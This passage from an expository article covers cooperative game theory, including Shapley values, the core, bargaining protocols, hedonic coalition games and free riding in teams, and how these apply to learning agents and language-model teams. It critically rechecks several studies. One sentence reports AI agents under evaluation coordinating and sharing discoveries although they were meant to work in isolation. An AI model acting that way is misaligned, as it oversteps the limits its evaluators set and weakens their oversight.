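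The Shapley value lies in the core here because each agent adds more to a larger group. C, for example, adds 1 alone, 3 to either of the others and 4 to both. Game theorists call such games convex. *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the proof. In any order of arrival, the members of a group together get at least what the group could earn on its own, so no group would earn more by leaving. Every row of the table is therefore in the core, and so is the average of the rows, which is the Shapley value.

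If the game isn't convex, the two standards can disagree. When working as three costs 4, the three agents earn 8, and the Shapley value gives A and B 10/3 each and C 4/3. A and B would leave, because together they get 20/3 and could earn 8 as a pair. No split of the 8 would keep everyone, since A and B need all of it and C needs at least 1. If A and B form a pair instead and C works alone, the only stable division gives A and B 4 each. If A took 5, B would have 3 and C would have 1, but B and C could earn 5 together.

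The Shapley value and the core also disagree when agents can replace each other. Suppose a job that pays 1 needs C, who owns the only van, and one helper, who can be either A or B. The Shapley value gives C 2/3 and the helpers 1/6 each, but the only split in the core gives C everything. If A got even a little, B and C could do the job without A and divide A's share between them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes from this kind of case that Shapley shares are a better signal for learning agents, because a small change in the teams' values changes the shares only a little. It treats the core as the relevant test when the agents have independent owners who might withdraw them.

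### A game with no stable split

Bachrach and colleagues describe a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern and earn a total of 1, and all three together also earn 1. The small party is therefore as useful a partner as the large ones, so the Shapley value gives each party a third of the total.

Suppose any two of three agents can earn 1 together, and all three together also earn 1. No split is stable, so the core is empty. Each pair must get at least 1, or it could do better on its own, so the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 3. That sum counts each agent twice, so the three agents would need at least 1.5 in total, but they have only 1. For example, if A and B agree on half each, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A can then offer C 0.5, and the offers can continue forever.

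*Neural Payoff Machines* (Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual fallback, the least core, which is the set of splits that minimize the most any group could gain by leaving. Here the only such split is the equal one, under which any pair could gain 1/3 by leaving. The agents would stay together if a pair faced a penalty of at least 1/3 for leaving.

When the core is empty, the outcome depends on the rules of bargaining. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol divide a sum by majority vote over three rounds, with one proposal per round, and propose in that order. In the last round Carol needs one other vote, so she gives Bob something and Alice nothing. Because Alice expects nothing from the last round, Bob can win her vote in the second round while keeping the whole sum. Carol then expects nothing from the second round, so Alice can win her vote in the first round while keeping everything.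 People did not play this way in the laboratory experiment of *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), where the first proposer's share fell from one-round to two-round games and fell again with three rounds.

### Five agents and a threshold

Bachrach and colleagues generalise the parliament in an experiment with five agents. Each agent has a weight, and any team whose weights add up to at least 15 can do the task, but only one team gets the reward. In one example the weights are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

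| Weight | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 17% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 20% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 23% | 23.3% |
| 9 | 26% | 31.7% |

In every order of arrival, one agent brings the group up to the threshold and collects the whole reward, so an agent's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it does this. The agents with 7 and 8 have equal shares because each can reach 15 with either of two partners, and any three agents are enough. The agent with 5 can't reach 15 with any single partner.

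The core is empty in this example because any four agents can earn the reward without the fifth. A core split would therefore have to give every agent nothing, yet still hand out the whole reward. Bachrach and colleagues drew the weights at random around an average of 6, so any four agents could nearly always reach 15 without the fifth. Nearly all of their games had an empty core, so the Shapley value is the more useful comparison.

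The agents bargained under two sets of rules. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team that reaches the threshold and a division of the reward in whole units. If everyone on the proposed team accepts, its members receive their shares and the game ends. If anyone refuses, there is a fixed probability that the game ends and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, it continues with a new proposer.

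In Team Patches, agents move around a 15 by 15 grid with a few coloured areas, and each sets the smallest share of the reward it will accept. The agents standing in one area form a team if their combined weight reaches the threshold and their combined demands don't exceed the reward. With the weights above and a reward of 7, the agents with weights 7 and 8 can form a team by demanding 3 and 4. The agents with weights 6 and 9 also reach the threshold, but they can't form a team if each demands 4, because the total of 8 exceeds the reward. If the agents reach no agreement within 100 steps, they all get nothing.

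Each agent learned by reinforcement, adjusting its own neural network after every game according to the reward it had won. The agents saw no examples of human bargaining and were not told to be fair. They trained against one another for 500,000 games on 150 sets of game weights, and Bachrach and colleagues then tested them on 50 sets they hadn't seen.

The agents learn how to play because the best strategy is usually too hard to work out. It can be worked out for a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed number of rounds. Suppose five agents have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the threshold is 1 and the reward is 20 units. In the last round, any agent will accept 1 unit because refusing would leave it with nothing, so the proposer recruits two partners for 1 unit each and keeps 18. Before the last proposer is picked, each heavy agent can expect 4.4 units and each light one about 3.7,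 so one round earlier they will refuse anything less.

Working backwards through ten rounds gives each heavy agent 31.5% of the reward and each light one 12.4%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own play. The Shapley values are similar, at 30% and 13.3%. With a single round, the shares would be 22% and 18.7%, so most of the heavy agents' advantage comes from being able to refuse and wait.

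### How the learners did

Bachrach and colleagues compared the learners with hand-written bots in Propose-Accept. One bot picks a workable team at random and offers its members shares in proportion to their weights. It accepts an offer of its proportional share half the time, and better offers more often. A stronger bot does the same with Shapley values instead of weights. They put a bot in one seat alongside four learners and compared its winnings with those of a learner in the same seat among five learners. The learner won 0.203 of the reward on average, the weight bot 0.178 and the Shapley bot 0.185.

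If a group of five always agrees, each member wins about a fifth, so 0.203 mainly shows that the learners rarely failed to reach a deal. The bots fell short by about a tenth, which is more informative. They were not strong opponents, though, since they rejected half of the offers they considered fair. Bachrach and colleagues say that a carefully built bot might beat the learners, and claim only that the learners bargain sensibly without hand-written rules for each new protocol.

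The payments came close to the Shapley value in both games. Bachrach and colleagues plotted the payments against the Shapley values for 20 sets of weights, and most of the points lie near the line where the two are equal. However, many agents had Shapley values near 20%, where an equal split would also fit well. The fit was worse for unequal weights. Strong agents got more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the gap between their Shapley values.

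The researchers concluded that the deviation comes from the learning process, in which every agent has to adapt to four others that are also changing. They found evidence against another explanation, that the networks couldn't work out who was strong. A smaller network trained directly on correct answers predicted Shapley values well, and when the bargaining agents were told everybody's Shapley value, the payments deviated in the same way.

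In Team Patches, the heaviest agent's share also depended on where it started, which a value function leaves out. When it started next to a coloured area, it could begin bargaining early and won a large share. As the researchers moved its starting point up to ten squares away, its share dropped sharply because the others had time to agree without it, although its weight, and so its Shapley value, stayed the same.

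### Since 2020

Later work has addressed some limits of these 2020 results. The agents of Bachrach and colleagues knew all the weights and the threshold, so they could tell what any team would earn. Delivery companies thinking of sharing their rounds don't know what each possible group would save, because working that out for even one group means planning its routes.

Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to bargain for three companies, showing them only the locations of depots and customers. In one example, all three companies save 0.88 by cooperating. The first two save 0.76 as a pair, the first and third 0.24, and the second and third 0.01. If partners must share equally, the first two will leave out the third, since they get 0.38 each as a pair and 0.29 each as a three, but this forgoes 0.12 in savings. The Shapley value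 would give the companies about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.08, so the first two would get 0.80 between them and have no reason to leave out the third. The rule for sharing the reward can therefore determine which team forms.

In that study the researchers imposed equal shares, and the agents proposed the best team 79% of the time. Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, then let the agents bargain over the shares as well. They report that the outcomes correlate well with the Shapley value and that the method takes 88% less time to run. But correlation is a loose test of whether the outcomes match the Shapley value. Theory for this kind of bargaining predicts equal shares within the team that forms, which in the example gives two companies 0.38 each and the third nothing. Those payments also correlate with the Shapley value.

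Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that the agents will settle on an agreement. The learning rule in *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games* (2023) is guaranteed to reach a payoff split in the core if one exists, but that wouldn't help with the threshold games, where the core is nearly always empty.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model represent three groups, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, and another chose the single plan to put to a vote. If any representative voted no, every group got a fallback payment. In one game, the fallback payments were 41, 42 and 42, and the proposer was asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. It proposed 77, 33 and 71 instead, and the representative of the group offered 33 voted no. Another plan would have paid the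 proposer's group 57 and still given the other two more than the fallback.

Plans that helped all three groups passed in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Two of the four plans in each game helped every group, so a proposer choosing at random would have done about as well as that. Voters approved every plan that helped all three groups and blocked every plan that harmed any of them, so the failures came from the proposals. In separate games with another model, where a majority was enough to pass a plan, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at the expense of one group. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones might do better.

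### Credit among language models

Developers of language-model teams also need to divide credit, even when the agents aren't bargaining. They may want to reward each model during training for its contribution, or to identify a member that is making the team worse. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for both purposes, since an agent that makes its teams worse on average gets a negative share.

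*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that pursue their own rewards. Before acting, each model considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. After the task, each estimates its contribution and they negotiate a final division. In the simplest test, one agent must pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Neither can gain anything alone, and together they gain 9, so the Shapley value is 4.5 each. To reach that division, the agent that leaves should pay the other 5.5. The models consistently failed this test without negotiation and passed only some of the time with ordinary negotiation. With the full method, they cooperated and divided the gain roughly in line with their contributions.

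In a harder game, four heroes fight a monster. Attacking earns a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earns 0.5, but the team can't win without these actions. Models that only negotiated tended to attack. With Shapley-Coop, they shared the job of drawing the monster's attacks, and the team did better.

The results were less convincing in a simulated software company, where Hua and colleagues compared each model's reward with a measure of the work it had delivered. For one program, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, although the officer had done an estimated 5 to 12% of the work and the programmer 31 to 47%.

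The main objection to all such schemes is that the Shapley value depends on what every possible team would have earned, and almost none of those teams ever ran. The six roles in the software company could form 63 teams, including some without a programmer. Running them all is expensive, and Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that it may not measure each model's contribution correctly. Removing one model changes the text that later models read, and they may then respond differently for reasons that have little to do with the missing model's work.

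The usual response is sampling, in which a program draws some of the possible orders at random and averages what each agent adds. With 100 random orders, the estimate of A's share in the first example would typically be about 0.2 off the true 4.67, and 400 orders would halve that error. For twenty agents, 100 orders would involve at most 2,000 of the roughly one million possible teams. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) does something similar for the least core, by checking payments against a sample of teams. Sampling reduces the number of teams to run, but the sampled teams still have to run, and the later models still read different text. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* calculates both exact and sampled Shapley values, but only for simulated agents, and leaves testing on real language models for later.

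A shortcut that takes less computation is to remove one agent at a time from the full team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent's part of a recorded run, keeps the others' parts, and credits the agent with the drop in reward. These credits can differ greatly from Shapley values. In the game where any two of three agents earn 1, removing any one agent doesn't change the reward, so no agent gets credit. In the first example, the credits are 7, 7 and 4, which add up to 18, although the team earned 12.

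Shapley-Coop has the same problem, although it is named after the Shapley value. Its formula for the final division averages the difference one agent makes to the full team over all smaller teams, which gives the same number back. For the lever and the door, it would credit each agent with 9. This may do little harm because the models go on to negotiate, but they start from the wrong figures.

Jiang and colleagues estimate each agent's contribution from a single run. A language model reads the record of the run and traces each part of the answer that earned marks back to the statements it came from. If a part depends on what two agents contributed, the method assumes that a team would have earned those marks only if it included both. This gives every possible team a value, from which the method calculates each agent's Shapley value. On medical questions with three agents, it used 85.7% fewer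 calls to the model than running every team, because it needed one run instead of seven. Its rankings of the agents' contributions agreed fairly well with those from the full calculation (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The method relies on the model's judgement of which statement led to which, and it can't show how the remaining agents would have done without a colleague. Jiang and colleagues found that some agents contributed little to the answer but did a lot of damage when they failed.

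Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* that Shapley-Coop assumes all the agents work together and divides credit only within that one team.

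## Agents that choose their own partners

Sometimes a rule already fixes what each team member will get, so there is nothing to bargain over. Students on a group project usually all receive the same mark, and the members of a band may have agreed to split every fee equally. Each agent can then work out what it would get from any team and only has to decide whom to work with. Agents may also care who their teammates are for other reasons, such as friendship.

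The economists Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg studied such choices in *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980). In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. They were surprised to find that one coalition may have to give goods to another to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

Later work mostly leaves out the goods. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks all the coalitions it could belong to, including the one with only itself, and doesn't care how the others divide themselves up. With ten agents, each has 512 coalitions to rank. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) and *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) examine when agents with such preferences can settle on a partition.

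### What it means to settle

A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another team, or work alone, than stay where it is. This assumes that agents can move without permission. Under individual stability, any member of the receiving team can block a move that would leave that member worse off, and a partition is individually stable if every move an agent would like to make would be blocked. Every Nash-stable partition is also individually stable, because no agent wants to move.

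A partition of agents into teams is core-stable if no group of agents could form a new team that all of them prefer to their present ones. This applies the idea of the core from bargaining to agents who can choose their teammates but not their shares. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) also lists stricter versions, such as strong Nash stability, which also rules out several agents moving at once.

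A partition can be core-stable without being Nash-stable, or Nash-stable without being core-stable. Suppose five colleagues like working in pairs best, then in larger teams (the smaller the better), and like working alone least. Two pairs and one person alone is core-stable, because any new team would need someone from a pair, and the people in pairs already have the team size they like best. It isn't Nash-stable, because the fifth person would rather join one of the pairs. A team of three and a team of two is Nash-stable, since anyone who moved would end up alone or in a team at least as large. It isn't core-stable, because two members of the three would rather leave and form a pair. No partition of the five is both core-stable and Nash-stable. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) uses an example of this kind, in which everyone cares only about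 the size of the team.

### Two games that never settle

Ruth wants to work with Sam, and Sam wants to work alone. If they are apart, Ruth joins Sam, and if they are together, Sam leaves, so neither of the two possible partitions is Nash-stable. If Sam can veto Ruth's joining, working apart is individually stable. It is also core-stable, since Sam would never agree to form the pair.

A veto doesn't help in the next case. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each prefer any pair to being alone, and being alone to a team of three. Agent 1 prefers 2 to 3, agent 2 prefers 3 to 1, and agent 3 prefers 1 to 2. If 1 and 2 team up, 2 will leave 1 for 3, who is alone and will accept. Then 3 leaves 2 for 1, and 1 leaves 3 for 2, which restores the first pair. If all three are alone, any two will pair up, and if all three are together, each would rather leave. So this game has no partition that is stable in any of the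 three senses.

The cycle resembles the endless offers among three agents when any two can earn the whole reward. Those agents can try to keep a partner by offering a bigger share, but agents in a hedonic game have no share to offer.

### When the moves must come to an end

Bogomolnaia and Jackson found a condition that rules out both failures. Suppose each agent gives every other agent a number, positive for someone it likes working with and negative for someone it doesn't, and values a team by the sum of the numbers it gave its teammates, with being alone worth zero. If the numbers are also mutual, so that A's number for B equals B's number for A, a Nash-stable partition always exists, and the agents will find one by moving, one at a time, whenever they would gain by it.

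For example, let the number for A and B be 3, for B and C 5, and for A and C −4. The total is the sum of the numbers for all pairs in the same team, so it is 0 when everybody is alone. If A joins B, A gains 3 and the total rises to 3. If B then leaves A for C, B gets 5 instead of 3, and the total rises by 2, to 5. A would get 3 − 4 = −1 by joining B and C, so A stays alone, and nobody else wants to move.

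When an agent moves, the total rises by exactly what that agent gains, because only the pairs it belongs to change. A lost 3 when B left, but the total already includes that loss, since each pair counts once in it. Every voluntary move therefore raises the total, so the agents can never return to an earlier partition. Because the number of partitions is finite, the moves must eventually stop, and they stop only when nobody wants to move.

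Ruth and Sam break the condition because their feelings aren't mutual. The cycle of three breaks it too. Mutual numbers would have to be larger for 1 and 2 than for 1 and 3, larger for 1 and 3 than for 2 and 3, and larger for 2 and 3 than for 1 and 2, which is impossible.

Even with this guarantee, the agents may need a very large number of moves to settle. *Computing Stable Outcomes in Symmetric Additively Separable Hedonic Games* examines how hard it is to compute a stable partition under several rules about who may move. The agents can also stop at a partition with a total far below the best possible, because two agents who would gain by leaving together may each lose by leaving first. A core-stable partition may not exist, even when the numbers are mutual.

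Sönmez and colleagues give a different condition for core stability. Every set of agents must contain a team whose members all consider it the best team available within that set. That team forms first, and none of its members has a reason to leave. The remaining agents then form teams in the same way until everyone has a place. For example, the condition holds if everyone wants to work in a pair with the ablest partner available and all agree on how able each agent is. The two ablest choose each other, then the next two, and so on. The result is stable, but it puts the weakest agents together, which an employer may want to avoid.

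Without such a condition, even deciding whether a stable partition exists can be hard. For Nash stability in hedonic games, the decision is NP-complete, like finding the most valuable partition in the earlier problem.

### Students who chose their teams, their ideas or both

Teams can do poor work even when nobody wants to leave them. *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on whether people who choose their own partners do better work. In a compulsory business course at a German university, 939 engineering students worked in 310 teams, nearly all of three people. Over 11 weeks, each team developed a business idea and wrote an investor pitch of at most ten slides.

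The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group chose both their teammates and their idea, one chose only teammates, one chose only the idea, and one chose neither. Those who could choose teammates had about half an hour in a hallway to find them, and a bell rang every two minutes to encourage them to talk to somebody new. Tutors told the others whom they would work with. Teams that couldn't choose an idea received one of 15 prepared ones.

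Three evaluators from a pool of 40 entrepreneurs and investors scored each pitch without seeing the team's names. They rated its novelty, feasibility and market potential, estimated how likely it was to succeed and how likely they were to invite the team to a meeting, and divided an imaginary million dollars among the pitches they had read. Boss and colleagues combined the six measures into one index. The table shows how far each group's average was above that of the students who chose nothing, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The adjusted figures account for differences between tutors, evaluators, semesters and the order in which evaluators read the pitches.

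| What the students chose | Gain, unadjusted | Gain, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates only | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Idea only | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Choosing the idea clearly helped. The gain from choosing teammates is less certain, since it is tiny before the adjustment and only marginally significant in the stricter of two statistical models. The gain from choosing both could be due to chance. Among students who could choose their idea, randomly assigned teams did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than teams whose members had picked each other.

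The gain doesn't seem to come from better ideas. When 20 online raters compared 15 of the students' own ideas with the 15 prepared ones, they saw no significant difference. Students who chose their idea reported that it suited their interests and skills better, which accounted for about 13% of the gain.

Students who could choose their teammates tended to pick people they had already said they wanted to work with. Their teams were less diverse in gender, field of study and time at the university. Existing ties seem to account for about 18% of the gain from choosing teammates. The gain from choosing the idea shrank when students also chose their teammates, but existing ties don't explain this, and the lower diversity explains little of it.

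Boss and colleagues suspect overconfidence. A team of friends with an idea of their own may be satisfied too early and stop looking for problems. Teams with both choices rated their own chance of success about 14 percentage points higher than teams with no choice did, while the evaluators rated it only about 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures fit the explanation, but the students gave their estimates at the end of the course, so the estimates can't show that confidence made anyone work less. Attendance was no lower in the teams with both choices.

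Members of the teams with both choices were also 9 percentage points less likely to leave than members of teams with no choice. Although these teams held together best, evaluators judged that they did no better than teams the researchers had put together at random. The result might differ in a company, where a manager who knows people's skills can do better than random assignment, or where people have more than half an hour to find partners.

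In this experiment, the best way to choose a team seems to have depended on whether the team could choose its task. Hedonic games leave this out because they give each agent one fixed ranking of companions.

### Language models that choose their teams

Pappu and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI formed a group without being asked, shared discoveries and coordinated their work, although they were supposed to work in isolation. A few months earlier, Guo and colleagues had published an experiment that directly asked language models which team they wanted to be in.

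The experiment used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. Each agent had scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, based on tests of its model. Each episode began with a question and a division of the six agents into teams. In each round, every agent chose whether to stay or move, and one of those that chose to move did so. The episode ended when every agent chose to stay, or after 30 rounds, which counted as a failure. There were 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six ways of choosing.

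When the researchers only asked the models for their preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in a partition they counted as Nash-stable. The figure was 58.4% when they told the models to reason step by step, and 73.2% with their own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought. That prompt tells the model to work in a fixed order. It must list what each member can do, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would perform, consider the overhead of coordinating, and then state a preference.

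The share of questions answered correctly also rose, from 72% with the plain request to 81% with the new prompt. Here too, the most stable teams weren't the most accurate. When all six agents ran on Claude, 81.2% of episodes were stable but accuracy was 74%, while the mixed group was stable less often and more accurate.

### Checking the numbers

Guo and colleagues define a team's value with a formula, which makes it possible to check which partitions are Nash-stable. The formula averages the highest member score in each of the three skills, then subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members share the result equally. The paper's worked example has three agents, with scores of (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76).

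| Team | Average of best scores | Cost | Team's value | Each member gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Guo and colleagues calculate the values for agents 1 and 2 together and for all three agents, and conclude that the larger team covers more skills but gives each member less. They don't calculate what each agent would get alone, which is about three times what any of them gets in a pair.

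Under the formula, any team of two or more has a member who would do better alone, whatever the scores. A team's best scores add up to no more than the total of its members' scores, so an equal split of the team's performance gives each member at most the average of what they would score alone. The cost per member is 0.15 × k^0.3, which is more than the 0.15 for an agent alone. Each member's share after costs is therefore below the average of what the members would get alone, so at least one of them would gain by leaving. Only the partition with every agent alone can be Nash-stable.

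That partition is stable for the six agents in the experiment. By the formula, each agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair and about 0.04 in a team of three, while a team of four or more has a negative value. The conclusion also holds for the four other settings of the coordination cost tested in an appendix.

With the new prompt, episodes ended with an average of 2.8 teams and 2.1 members per team. There are six teams when everyone is alone and at least one otherwise, so at most about 36% of episodes can have ended with everyone alone. Yet 73.2% were counted as stable. By the formula, only the partition with everyone alone is stable, so at least roughly half of the partitions counted as stable were not.

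In one episode that Guo and colleagues describe as a success, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined a team of two because its mathematics would complement their factual knowledge, and the agents soon settled. By the formula, the agent earned 0.57 before the move and 0.04 after it.

This is because the researchers didn't use the formula to test whether a partition was stable. They asked each model, three times for each possible move, whether it would prefer to be in a different team, and took the majority answer. The full prompt in the appendix lists the abilities of the two teams and asks for an estimate of their performance and overhead, but it doesn't contain the formula. The models could see a partner's high scores, which gave them reason to join, but had no way of knowing how much overhead the partner would add.

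The 73.2% therefore measures how often the models settled on teams that they said they were content with. The improvement over the other prompts may well be real, but it isn't evidence that the models found partitions that are stable under the theory. The greedy baseline has the same problem. Its rule sends each agent to the team that gives it the highest payoff, which by the formula means working alone. The agents should therefore all have split up and stayed apart, yet Guo and colleagues report that only 52.1% of those episodes were stable.

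The paper's main theoretical claim is that stability depends on consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Consistency rose from 0.64 with the plain request to 0.86 with the new prompt, and stability rose almost exactly in step with it across five conditions. But some of that link comes from the method. If stability is tested by repeatedly asking the models whether they want to move, models that keep changing their answers will tend to fail, even if their teams are good.

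The paper's theory also doesn't fit the teams that formed. Guo and colleagues estimate that the models reliably pick the better of two teams when the difference in earnings is more than about 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model. Each of these six agents would earn at least 0.32 more alone than in any team, so models that valued teams by the formula should have chosen to work alone.

In the appendices, raising the cost setting from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the average team from 2.4 members to 1.8, although nothing in the prompt would have told the models about the change. Either the models received information that isn't in the prompt, or the researchers produced the table in some other way.

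Guo and colleagues also report that agreement gets harder as the group grows. Episodes with four agents ended in a partition the models accepted 82.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for episodes with ten. This pattern is plausible because each extra agent might prefer to move and gives the others another possible team-mate to consider. The researchers suggest splitting groups of more than about 15 agents into smaller ones first.

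## Effort when the output is shared: theory and a garment factory

Agents who have found a team they don't want to leave still have to decide how hard to work in it. When a team shares its output, a member who works harder does all of the extra work but receives only part of the gain. This makes it tempting to free ride, which means contributing little while still taking a share of the output.

### Four people sharing equally

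Suppose the output of four people is the sum of their efforts, and effort e costs the person who makes it e²/2. Extra effort always adds 1 to output per unit, but it costs more the harder the person is already working. Its cost per unit reaches 1 at e = 1, so that is the best effort for the team. If all four work at that level, they produce 4 at a total cost of 2, leaving a surplus of 2.

If they split the output equally, each member gets only a quarter of what their extra effort produces, so each stops at e = 0.25. Output is then 1, the total cost is 0.125 and the surplus is 0.875. Each member ends up with about 0.22, whereas full effort by everyone would have given each 0.5. Knowing this doesn't change their choice, because if the other three work at full effort, the fourth gets 0.5 by doing the same and 0.78 by dropping to 0.25.

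Adding members makes the loss bigger.

| Members | Effort of each | Output | Surplus | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |

Ten people who share the output equally produce exactly what one person would produce alone. Unequal shares don't raise the output either. A member with share s works up to e = s, so total effort equals the sum of the shares, which is always 1. Paying members what they add, as the Shapley value does, would require knowing what each one added.

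### Watching the workers, or keeping the money

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. The total weight they load doesn't show how much each man contributed, so Alchian and Demsetz argued that someone has to specialise in monitoring the others. The monitor might slack too, so the monitor, who in their account is the firm's owner, should receive whatever is left after the workers are paid their agreed wages.

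Bengt Holmström gave a different answer in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), where "moral hazard" means the temptation to slack when nobody can see it. He first proved that if only the total output is visible, no rule that always divides exactly that total among the members, equally or otherwise, can make the best effort levels a Nash equilibrium.

The four-person example shows why. Suppose a rule kept everyone at full effort, with an output of 4. A member who dropped to 0.9 would reduce output to 3.9 and save 0.095 in effort. To prevent this, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least 0.095 whenever output is 3.9. But nobody can tell which of the four slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by the same amount, at least 0.38 in all. Output has fallen by 0.1, so a team that hands out everything it produces can cut total pay by only 0.1. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*,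 a set of lecture notes on the article, points out that a quick proof by calculus covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, while the longer argument also covers rules with sudden jumps, such as bonuses.

A team can avoid the theorem's result if it doesn't have to distribute all its output. Suppose each member receives 1 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. A member who expects the others to work at full effort gains 0.5 by doing the same and nothing by slacking, so full effort is now an equilibrium.

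It is also an equilibrium for everyone to do nothing. If the other three do nothing, the fourth would have to produce all 4 alone, at a cost of 8, for a reward of 1. In other equilibria, three members each work at 4/3, which costs them 0.89 for a reward of 1, while the fourth does nothing and collects the same pay. Paying each member less than 0.89 prevents this, because the three would then be paid less than their effort costs them. Border's version of the rule allows such lower pay, since it requires only that each member's pay exceed the cost of full effort, here 0.5, and that total pay be less than the output. Some of the output is then not paid out even when the team succeeds, and it is still an equilibrium for everyone to do nothing.

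The rule also needs someone outside the team. If output comes to 3.9, the rule requires four people to give up 3.9 that they could share. They would rather share it, and since they all know this in advance, the threat isn't credible. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, makes this objection to teams that promise to destroy their own output. An outsider who is entitled to keep the output when the team misses its target has no reason to let the team share it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the Nobel prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, calls this person the budget breaker and presents the result as a reason for firms to have outside owners. Unlike the owner in Alchian and Demsetz's account, the budget breaker doesn't have to monitor anyone.

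The outsider may be tempted to cheat, however. In the example, the outsider gets nothing if the team succeeds, but could secretly pay one member 0.6 to stay idle. Output would fall to 3, leaving the outsider with 2.4 after the bribe, and the other three members would have worked for nothing. The idle member would also gain, since honest work brings only 0.5. Eswaran and Kotwal raised this problem in 1984, and 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organisation"), reviews their argument that efficiency is no longer certain once an outsider profits from the team's failure.

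There are two ways to keep the money inside the team, each of which drops one of Holmström's assumptions. The first gives up the theorem's requirement that efforts be exactly the best ones. The Academy notes that later work often came close to the best efforts while still paying out everything, by having members depart from them slightly in a way that makes a cheat easier to identify. The second relies on members who dislike risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract, under which a team that misses its target punishes everyone except one member, chosen at random, who collects the money. Average pay falls no more than output does, but the gamble is unpleasant enough to deter slacking, though I doubt many partnerships would agree to it.

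### Slacking in the laboratory

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several pay rules on 408 paid volunteers. In their model, six workers each choose an effort between 0 and 100. The best effort for the group is 75, but when output is shared equally, each worker does best by choosing 12.5. In groups that shared equally, effort moved towards 12.5 by the end of the experiment.

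The experiment also added luck, which raised or lowered output by up to 40. Under a target rule modelled on Holmström's, the group shared all its revenue if output reached 450, and otherwise each worker got only 1.125. Six workers who each choose an effort of 75 produce exactly 450 before luck, so even if nobody slacked, they would miss the target and lose nearly all their pay about half the time. Nalbantian and Schotter could still choose a penalty wage that made 75 an equilibrium for workers who care only about average pay, so VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* goes too far in concluding that such a harsh penalty won't work when output is uncertain.

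Having parts of the group compete for fixed prizes produced higher average output than any of the target rules. Monitoring also drew high effort, but only when slackers were very likely to be caught, which makes it expensive. Groups carried habits formed under one pay rule into the next. Target rules may be especially sensitive to these habits, because both full effort and no effort can be equilibria under them, and the outcome depends on what members expect of one another.

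### The sewers at Koret

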